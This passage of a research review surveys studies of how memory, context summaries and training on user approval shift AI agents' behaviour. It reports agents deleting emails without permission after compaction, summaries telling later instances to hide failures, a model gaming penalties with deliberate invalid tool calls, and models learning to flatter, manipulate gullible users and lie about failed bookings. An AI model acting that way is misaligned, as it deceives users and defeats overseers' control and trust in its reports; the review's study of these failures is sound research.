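| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 49.8 to 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 55.4 to 60.6 |

All four models resisted well without memory and much less well with it, even with the simplest memory system, which only looks up passages from past conversations. The test has just 100 questions of this kind, and the models are small or older. But the drop is large and in the same direction as Bensal and colleagues' results on moral questions.

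A model can also reach a similar answer for different reasons. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in a model's reasoning on 422 open-ended questions about subjects such as careers, money and ethics. Three annotators had agreed that the asker's identity should not affect any of the answers. The researchers put a statement about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability, before each question. A model then labelled each step of the reply's reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or attending to someone's inner experience. In one case, a statement about the user shifted the reasoning from protection and ethical responsibility to emotional depth and authentic connection.

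To measure the shift, Fang and colleagues compared each sequence of labels with the sequence for the same question without the statement. They report the average shift beyond ordinary variation between replies, in standard deviations. This effect size ranged from 0.35 to 0.98 across four models and ten kinds of attribute, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Qwen3-4B were at the upper end, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 0.5. Statements that a user was transgender or disabled generally caused some of the largest shifts. Filler words and stray punctuation caused no significant shift, so not every change in the prompt affects the measure.

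These figures measure how much the reasoning changed, but they give little evidence of whether it became more flattering. They also describe the reasons a model writes down, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer. The experiment simulated memory by attaching one fact to one question, so a real set of notes could have a larger or smaller effect.

Some evidence suggests that personalization does not always make models more sycophantic. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization generally made replies more emotionally validating, but models became more independent when acting as advisers and less independent when acting as peers. On questions with objective answers, personalization did not add to the harm from ordinary sycophancy. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that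 a remembered mistake reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions from 56% to 40%. Their notes pointed to a specific wrong answer, which may harm accuracy more than a general description of a user does.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Most of the countermeasures that researchers have tried reduce sycophancy, but many also make the assistant worse at using notes it should use.

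| Study | Countermeasure | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensal and colleagues | Warn the model that notes may be misconceptions | Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Accuracy on a memory test fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Bensal and colleagues | Include the assistant's replies in extraction | Fell to 20.3% | Accuracy rose to 75.2%, but notes mixed up who had said what |
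| Bensal and colleagues | Replace notes with a prose summary of the conversation | Fell to 12.8% | Accuracy rose to 75.7%, but the summaries had no way to absorb updates |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Admit only notes very similar to the question | Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Have a second model choose the notes | Sycophancy barely changed | Failures to use helpful notes rose from 19% to 27% |
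| Xiang and colleagues | Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate | Accuracy when evidence and memory conflicted rose by 9.8 points with A-Mem | Accuracy on personalised requests fell by 13 to 21 points across settings |
| Hu and colleagues | Filter or compress notes after retrieval | Overall scores rose by up to 20% | The most effective methods reduced memory performance by up to 8.5% |
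| Fang and colleagues | Train small models to ignore irrelevant attributes | Qwen3-4B's drift score fell from 0.242 to 0.204 | Strict instruction-following fell from 53% to 47% |

The strict similarity filter worked mostly by removing nearly everything, including the helpful notes. The second model probably failed because a user's opinion on a subject is relevant to a question about that subject, so a filter that looks for relevance will let it through.

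Instructions can work better if they specify what the model should use a note for. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method that repeatedly revised a prompt in response to a model's failures. The resulting prompt instructed the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It balanced safety and usefulness better than a prompt written from the scoring rules. An instruction to ignore notes unless strictly necessary also reduced sycophancy, but it suppressed useful personalization.

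Asking the model to check itself can make its answers less accurate. When Xiang and colleagues followed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers with "Are you sure?", average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system.

Training also had mixed results. Fang and colleagues tried DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several replies to the same question against one another. Both reduced drift in three small models. But after GRPO, human raters found one of them, Phi-4-mini, more easily distracted by irrelevant attributes, though they rated its answers as more helpful.

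Bensal and colleagues' summaries look the most promising, because they reduced sycophancy without hurting recall in the short term. Sycophancy was still more than twice as high with the summaries as with the full conversation. The researchers favour notes that record both positions and who held them, such as "the user believes antibiotics cure colds; the assistant explained that they do not", but have not yet tested them. Jain and colleagues tested no countermeasure, but they suggest showing users which notes shaped an answer and letting them turn personalization down.

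### Changed values or a changed picture of the user

None of the memory evaluations changed a model's weights, so any change in values is a property of the model and its notes together. Users interact with that combination every day, and its tendencies last as long as the notes do.

Even then, a different answer doesn't necessarily mean different values. A doctor who learns of an allergy prescribes another drug while still wanting the patient to recover. Similarly, a model may judge an act as it did before and have learned only what this user thinks or how gently to put things. The political mirroring seems to fit this explanation, because it depended on an accurate picture of the student. The advice results fit it less well. If the models had been tailoring their verdicts to each student, a better grasp of the student's personality should have made some difference, but Jain and colleagues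 detected none.

Researchers could tell the two apart by keeping the notes in place and changing whom the question is about. Suppose a note records that the user sees nothing wrong with reading a partner's messages. If the note has changed only what the model believes about the user, the model should report that opinion correctly when asked, and still advise against the practice when the question concerns a stranger. If it now approves of strangers doing it too, the note has changed how the model judges the act. The test should cover choices as well as opinions, since Geng and colleagues found that these can change independently within a conversation. It should also include a no-memory control and a run with another person's notes.

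Bensal and colleagues' warning prompt comes close to part of this test. It warned the model that the notes might be mistaken and instructed it to judge each question as a neutral third party. Sycophancy on moral questions fell by about 14 points, which suggests that without the prompt the model was sometimes trying to answer as the user would. In more than a quarter of its answers, the model still switched to the user's side. In those cases, the notes may have changed the model's judgement, or the model may have failed to follow the instruction.

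These studies do not measure drift over time. They compare answers with and without notes at a single moment, and their notes come from invented profiles or from conversations in which the assistant had no notes yet. In a real product, notes influence replies, replies influence what the user says next, and the system stores that as well. A user whose assistant keeps agreeing may state the same opinion more firmly each month, and the notes would then record a firmer opinion. Researchers could look for this in a longer experiment by saving a user's notes every month and giving each version to the same model with the same questions.

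## Experiments with agents that store and reuse their own experience

An agent that answers a shop's emails can save what it did in each case and how the case turned out, then look up similar cases when a new email arrives. If refunds earned five-star ratings last month, that record can be in the agent's context when a customer complains today. People's past approval then influences the agent's next decision, even though its weights haven't changed.

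### Separating memory from a changing workload

Counting such an agent's mistakes over several months can be misleading, because its tasks may change during that time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents that answered 1,867 real emails from one Enron employee's mailbox, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. Safety violations increased as the agents worked through the mailbox, even for an agent with no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, and the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive. An agent could therefore do worse each month without having learned anything from the month before.

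To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers kept the test requests the same and changed only how much the agent had stored. They replayed a stream of office work, and after every 200 interactions they froze the agent's memory and gave it the 40 test requests, so it saved nothing from them. The same model also answered each request with no memory.

For a memory design a, a request x counts as a memory-induced violation, written U_a(x, ℓ) = 1, if three things are true. A judge model finds the answer with memory unsafe, it finds the answer without memory safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. Otherwise U_a(x, ℓ) is 0. The violation rate is the average over all the requests:

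q_a(ℓ) = average of U_a(x, ℓ)

If 12 of the 40 requests met the conditions after 2,000 interactions, q_a(2000) would be 0.3.

The team tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The rate usually rose as the memory grew. In the invented workplaces it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through the history, while a design that favours recent interactions often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern.

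Memory designs that summarise could create new problems by merging facts. In one case, an agent's memory condensed two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

Shuffling the past interactions mostly preserved the upward trend, so the content of the memory mattered more than the order in which the agent acquired it. The main exception was a design that arranges memories in a tree, where a full shuffle substantially lowered the violation rate.

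The researchers picked the hard requests from those on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot, so they warn against treating these figures as rates of harm in deployment. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

The judge also raised many false alarms. A human check confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the whole curve equally and so can't produce the trend. But in some false alarms, the judge attributed private details to the agent when they appeared only in the retrieved memories, and such errors could become more common as a memory fills up.

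A second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no judge. The researchers planted unique passwords and keys in the files of two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, then searched the agents' replies, files and logs for them. In each of 20 tasks, the agent's memory held a note it had written about an earlier job, and following the note carelessly would expose a secret. The researchers kept the note the same but surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed secrets more often as this material grew. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw.

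The office results mostly concern privacy, unauthorised promises and outdated facts. An agent whose commitment to privacy never changed could still leak more as it stored more secrets. The password results come closer to a change in values, because the agents handled the same note less carefully. The researchers offer two explanations: a long memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and routine talk of configurations makes handling passwords seem normal. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would resemble a change in values.

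Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories before the agent replies. It caught 97.0% of violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar's office. Based on its other scores, nearly half of its warnings at the practice and more than half at the registrar's office were false alarms, so a system that ignored its memory after every warning would lose a lot of useful information.

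### Personal tastes in professional tasks

Notes about a user can affect an agent's actions as well as its answers. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 invented scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. In one, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When it then has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data, although the job calls for a thorough one.

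The main measure was the share of critical settings that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, this share was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories, and between 0.38 and 0.83 with memories that showed a taste such as impatience or thrift. The effect persisted with three common memory systems, which often saved a taste as a general instruction and dropped the personal context that would have shown it was irrelevant.

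MEMDRIFT is designed as a worst case, because a model rewrote the scenarios over several attempts to cause the most drift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tools' settings, such as "quick". When the researchers used memories without this overlap, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

Real tools have the same weakness. An automated scan marked 608 of 6,062 public tools as susceptible to drift. The researchers then caused drift in 42 of 50 marked tools, compared with 3 of 50 unmarked ones. In one case, the agent made a private code repository public.

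What Dabas and colleagues call drift is closer to sycophancy, because the agents deferred to a user's tastes when they should have ignored them. The agents also learned nothing from their own work.

### Learning from what earned good ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from their own experience. It uses "misevolution" to mean unintended changes that lead to bad outcomes.

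In one experiment, a customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B went through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

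If one rating can do this, a long record of good behaviour offers little protection. But the researchers inferred the cause from the logs. Deleting that memory and repeating the tests would show whether it was responsible.

A larger test used 40 handwritten histories from sales, service, medicine and finance, each recording an agent's past actions and the feedback on them. A medical agent that had done well in its history by reassuring people and suggesting deep breaths gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Across seven models, the agents made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories.

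This is some of the most direct evidence that stored approval can change how a model with fixed weights behaves. It doesn't show how much the approval contributed, because agents also tend to copy their own past actions, as Arike and colleagues found in their investment simulation. Testing the agent with a history of the same actions but poor ratings would separate the two effects.

An agent can start refusing fewer harmful requests even when nobody gives feedback on its refusals. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. A tendency to refuse such requests counts as a value here, so this is a change in values. However, the strategies were not compared with unrelated text of equal length, so it is hard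 to say how much their content mattered.

The researchers tried telling agents to treat memories only as reference and to decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9%, and the rate of unsafe choices in the handwritten cases fell to 51.4%. Neither rate returned to the level measured in agents without memory.

The researchers also tested models that had changed their own weights by training on tasks they generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every model, even though the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The two models they followed through 200 training steps declined gradually, whereas the service agent had declined suddenly. A separate agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites after its self-training. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.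 These models learned from success at tasks and not from anyone's approval, so their refusals seem to have declined as a side effect.

### How a few rewards can override training

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how rewarded rule-breaking could overturn an agent's trained behaviour. The agent breaks a rule, does better than usual, and records the result. That record makes another violation more likely, which can produce another success to record.

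The experiment tested the idea on single agents solving maths problems. An agent lost 0.2 points for answering a problem directly or 0.7 for using a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool on an easy problem that the agent can solve unaided wastes 0.5 points. On a hard problem, the tool improves the agent's expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

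The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one with DPO and one with GRPO. They then gave all the models easy problems, kept the results in context, and tested the models on hard problems.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at the start | After five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, at the start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
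| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original Qwen model and ended up less accurate. A handful of rewards in the context had cancelled the benefit of the training. The agents were right to skip the tool on easy problems, but they wrongly skipped it on hard ones too. Because the rewards eroded a work habit, the experiment provides more evidence about accuracy than about values.

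### When agents learn from one another

Agents that work in groups can also learn from other agents' choices. Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game in which each decided whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%. Otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent could therefore expect to gain by colluding only if it thought success was more likely than not. After every round, all the agents saw the others' choices and the outcome.

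Training against collusion reduced it at first. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained Qwen3-8B agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over the three rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough, because early successes attracted more agents. It declined, often to almost nothing, when success required six or eight, because early attempts failed. In one run with the GRPO version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

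This matches economic models in which a behaviour dies out below a critical number of adopters and spreads above it. But the agents' values may not have changed. In that run, the agents that held back at first reasoned that this was safest while they knew so little about the others. Once they had seen five agents succeed, colluding seemed likely to work. An agent that objected to collusion itself would have stayed out whatever the odds, so the training may have taught the agents to avoid risk more than to object to collusion.

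Researchers could check this by moving experienced agents into a new group and telling them how likely collusion is to succeed. If these agents still colluded more than newcomers given the same information, their experience would have changed something besides their expectations.

A second game more closely resembled social approval. Eight agents formed two camps, one trying to raise a number and the other to lower it. In each of six rounds, every agent proposed a value, scored the other proposals from 0 to 1 and commented on them. An agent counted as breaking its role if its proposal failed to move the number in its camp's direction.

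Agents broke their roles more often in lopsided groups, such as seven against one, where the minority tended to give way. Violations by GPT-4.1 mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B increased over the rounds. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to stick to its role had a low violation rate throughout, so group pressure does not always override training. Higher scores also gave a proposal more weight, so an unpopular agent lacked both approval and influence. We can't tell from this game whether agents gave in because they lacked approval or because they lacked influence.

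Experiments with small groups of agents in invented games are weak evidence that values will spread in a similar way between copies of a deployed model, as some people expect. This is especially so because these agents were following assigned roles or betting on one another's behaviour.

### What summaries leave out and what they add

A long-running agent also depends on the summaries it writes when its context fills up. A summary that is mostly about the next step of a task can leave out the rules for how to do the task.

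Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in only 13 sessions.

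Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar increase, from 0% to 30%, across seven models and nine kinds of rule. In the 81 compacted sessions that Chen checked, the agents never broke the rule when the summary included it, but they broke it in 40% of the sessions where the summary left it out. Context length did not explain the violations, since GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule when it could see the full history. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back. The agent had lost an instruction rather than changed its values, because it was still as willing to follow the rule as before.

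Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, by only 6 points. Models often uphold those norms because of their training, even when no instruction mentions them. The gap is some of the clearest evidence that fixed weights help keep values stable, because values from training mostly survived a process that erased rules held only in the context.

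Stronger models working on real tasks lose fewer instructions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of the instructions planted in long, often stitched-together histories. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

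Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. Salle and colleagues also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. An agent that is already cheating may have little reason to repeat the rule in its summary, so the cheating could have contributed to the loss.

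Summaries can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined 2,138 summaries by two small open models. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. Some false permissions arose because the summary left out that a person had withdrawn an earlier approval. Replacing false permissions with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

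Most of these errors concern instructions, but Chu also describes an OpenAI report that concerns honesty. During training, some models wrote summaries with instructions for the next instance to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for this, and said that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. An instance that reads such a summary treats it as its own notes, so one lapse could affect the rest of a long task.

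A fairly simple way to avoid losing rules is to store them outside the summary and add them back after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues built a separate tool to find users' instructions, and it kept more than 90% of them. Neither method would have helped the agent that learned to hand out refunds, because it had picked up a bad lesson rather than lost a rule.

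### How an agent's memory ages

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, which tests agents over 50 to 200 sessions. It covers ten memory systems and separates four ways memory can fail. The results below are among the worst for each kind of failure.

| Type of ageing | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Rewriting the memory drops details | Summaries by GPT-4o mini had lost 88% of the facts by session 50 |
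| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | A basic search system kept every fact, but its accuracy fell by 37 points |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | With GPT-4o mini, the Mem0 system did so for 87% of the facts that had changed |
| Maintenance | A change to the system removes knowledge | Swapping the model that managed one memory cost an extra 64 points of stored facts |

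No memory system did best on all four. Systems that kept everything tended to give outdated answers, while those that rewrote their memory within a fixed budget tended to lose facts that had never changed. The failures were hard to notice because the agents usually gave a fluent wrong answer and seldom replied "I don't know."

AgingBench measures accuracy, not values, but its method for finding the cause of a failure could work for both. It first replaces the agent's own search of its memory with a perfect one, then gives the agent the original evidence directly. If perfect search fixes the answer, retrieval was at fault. If only the original evidence fixes it, the agent had failed to store what it needed. If neither does, the model had the evidence but used it badly.

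The same steps could help explain why an agent has stopped refusing certain requests. It may never have saved the relevant rule, it may have failed to retrieve it, or it may have retrieved it and helped anyway, and only the last would suggest a change in values.

In the maintenance results, Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger model can lose more facts than its predecessor when it takes over a memory that rewrites itself. So if a company upgrades the model behind an agent, the new model may pass its tests with an empty memory but behave differently once it starts using the agent's months of notes.

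## Experiments in which feedback changes the weights

If a shop's agent has learned from its records that refunds lead to five-star ratings, the shop can remove that lesson by deleting the records. This no longer works once a developer has trained the model on those ratings, because the training has changed the model's weights.

### From a thumbs up to a new model

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

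The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write roughly 128,000 opening situations for conversations, such as a smoker asking whether it is too late to quit. They began each round by drawing 160 of these for each environment and having the current model reply.

A second model then plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers rank the conversations by rating and count the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, they train on ten of each and leave out the other 140.

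Next, an algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) adjusts the weights to make replies from the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those from the thumbs-down conversations less likely. KTO can use single rated replies, which are what a chatbot company usually gets from its users, whereas DPO needs two replies to the same message. The new model then replaces the old one in the next round of conversations.

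This last step lets small changes build up, because each round's examples come from a model that the previous round changed. The researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one.

### What earned approval

The experiment covered 28 sub-environments in four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
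|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat (12 sub-environments) | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to steal or gamble | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Help with bookings (4) | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky action (8) | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
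| Political questions (4) | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved safely almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist wanted to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid detection. The same pattern appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to Llama.

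The model's stated values did not change to match its behavior. When the researchers asked a model from the therapy setting whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered no. Yet it told a simulated user who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small hit to get through the week.

Williams and colleagues also had this model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

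### How the model picked out 2% of users

Most people who talk to a therapist do not want encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful support, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Notes on each user, presented as the assistant's memory, described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly.

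The model could learn to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

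In the original version, the bad behaviour depended on both the weights and the stored notes, because training changed how the model responded to a note that had been harmless before. Researchers who ran a no-memory control on such a model might see good behaviour return and blame the notes, even though the cause was the change in the weights.

Standard tests often failed to detect the problem too. The researchers gave their models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and models trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from it. The tests failed even though the new behaviour spread beyond its training setting. A model trained only on the advice conversations also lied consistently about bookings.

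### Safety data and filters

The researchers mixed ordinary safety training examples into every round, making up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was getting safer.

They also used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of the filter, and none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning their choice of destination. The filter missed many of these replies, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions said to treat hiding an error as deception.

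In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies, apparently from borderline conversations that the filter let through. Training reinforces tendencies shared across many conversations, which a filter can miss because it checks each conversation separately.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

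Williams and colleagues concede that some details of their setup are unrealistic. Their booking tool always fails, and their advice-seekers tend to give better ratings after doing something harmful. They argue that they only need to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not how often it does. Real users can reward bad replies because they enjoy agreement, judge a reply before its consequences arrive, or can't see what the assistant has done. Some may want to corrupt the model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study of real people in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

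The 2% figure is a share of conversations in which every user has brought a serious personal problem. In a general assistant, such conversations are a small part of the traffic, and gameable users would be a small part of that. Simulated users also rate every reply and tend to reward the same things, which makes it easy for a model to learn what earns approval. Real users express approval much less often. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the user messages in WildChat's million conversations and found that only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

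On the other hand, Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the share of gameable users fell, and a company has far more data than they did. For example, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a safety-trained model will learn to manipulate people if manipulation reliably earns approval, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in a product.

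### Learning from real conversations

Training on real chats has so far produced much less alarming results, partly because researchers have looked for different things. In WildChat, users gave feedback to improve an earlier answer in about 27% of their messages, and in 83% after the fifth turn. A model trained on such data therefore learns mainly from corrections.

Jin and colleagues used these corrections to rewrite the original answers. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. A second version of their method ranked new answers by how well they suited a summary of each user's past conversations. The resulting model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

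*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) introduces a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. Training then makes a word less likely if the complaint lowered its probability, and more likely if the complaint raised it. The model learns to answer the first time as it would have if it had already seen the complaint.

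Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported scores, including a rise from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval. The clearest loss was in Qwen3-4B, which fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. The five scores measure skills and general answer quality, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests or has become too agreeable.

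The method has no built-in way to separate good corrections from bad ones. In the coding assistant example, a user's claim to be a security professional may well make the model more willing to help. Training would make it more willing even when no one has made that claim. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of whichever user is talking, so the result depends heavily on who that user is.

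Both groups trained on stored conversations, and neither returned a trained model to the public to gather new reactions. Real feedback loops have produced some reward hacking, though milder than in the simulations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes a live test of three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. Two were trained to attract "Love" reactions from users. Greater emphasis on these reactions produced more of them, but the version with the most emphasis began to end conversations unnecessarily.

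Cursor originally threw out training examples in which its model Composer made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The product still seems to have improved for users. In tests of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%.

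Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because the users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but less so for a booking agent's customer, who finds out only at the airport that the booking is wrong.

### A year of nightly lessons

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found that it mattered a great deal whether users could see the result. Kongsilp gave a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. A judge chose which of the day's attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. The study followed 127 of these training runs, some for a year. The table shows scores out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks, on which the model started at about 13.

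| Who chose the lessons | Score after 14 days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 55 to 64 for the rest of a year |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that often took polite thanks for success | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | Not tested |
| A separate model that waited for a clear verdict | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 in those four after 60 days |

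The three failed runs in the third row collapsed after a single night. In each, the model had failed to buy anything, and the user had thanked it warmly for trying and left. One to three such conversations taught the model to stop buying things almost entirely. Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a correlation of −0.81.

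A judge that read reactions correctly could still choose bad lessons. In a customer service test, the simulated customers could see only the conversation, not whether the agent had changed their booking. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it chose were failures because the customers had thanked the agent for work it had not done. Williams and colleagues' booking agent exploited the same limit on what users could see by lying.

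Kongsilp measured a skill, in a model far smaller than a commercial assistant, but the results are still a reason to be wary of short tests of any learned tendency, including a value. After two weeks, four of the five runs in the last row looked nearly as good as training on the true outcome. By day 60 those four had lost most of their gains, apparently because they received too few lessons, though the lessons had stayed accurate. If a company's users seldom react to a refusal, feedback may do little to keep the model refusing.

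### Competing for an audience

Approval can also come from an audience that chooses between competing messages. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages at a time. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said about both messages.

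GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged for three kinds of falsehood.

| Problem and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresented products, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| False campaign claims, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
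| False campaign claims, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
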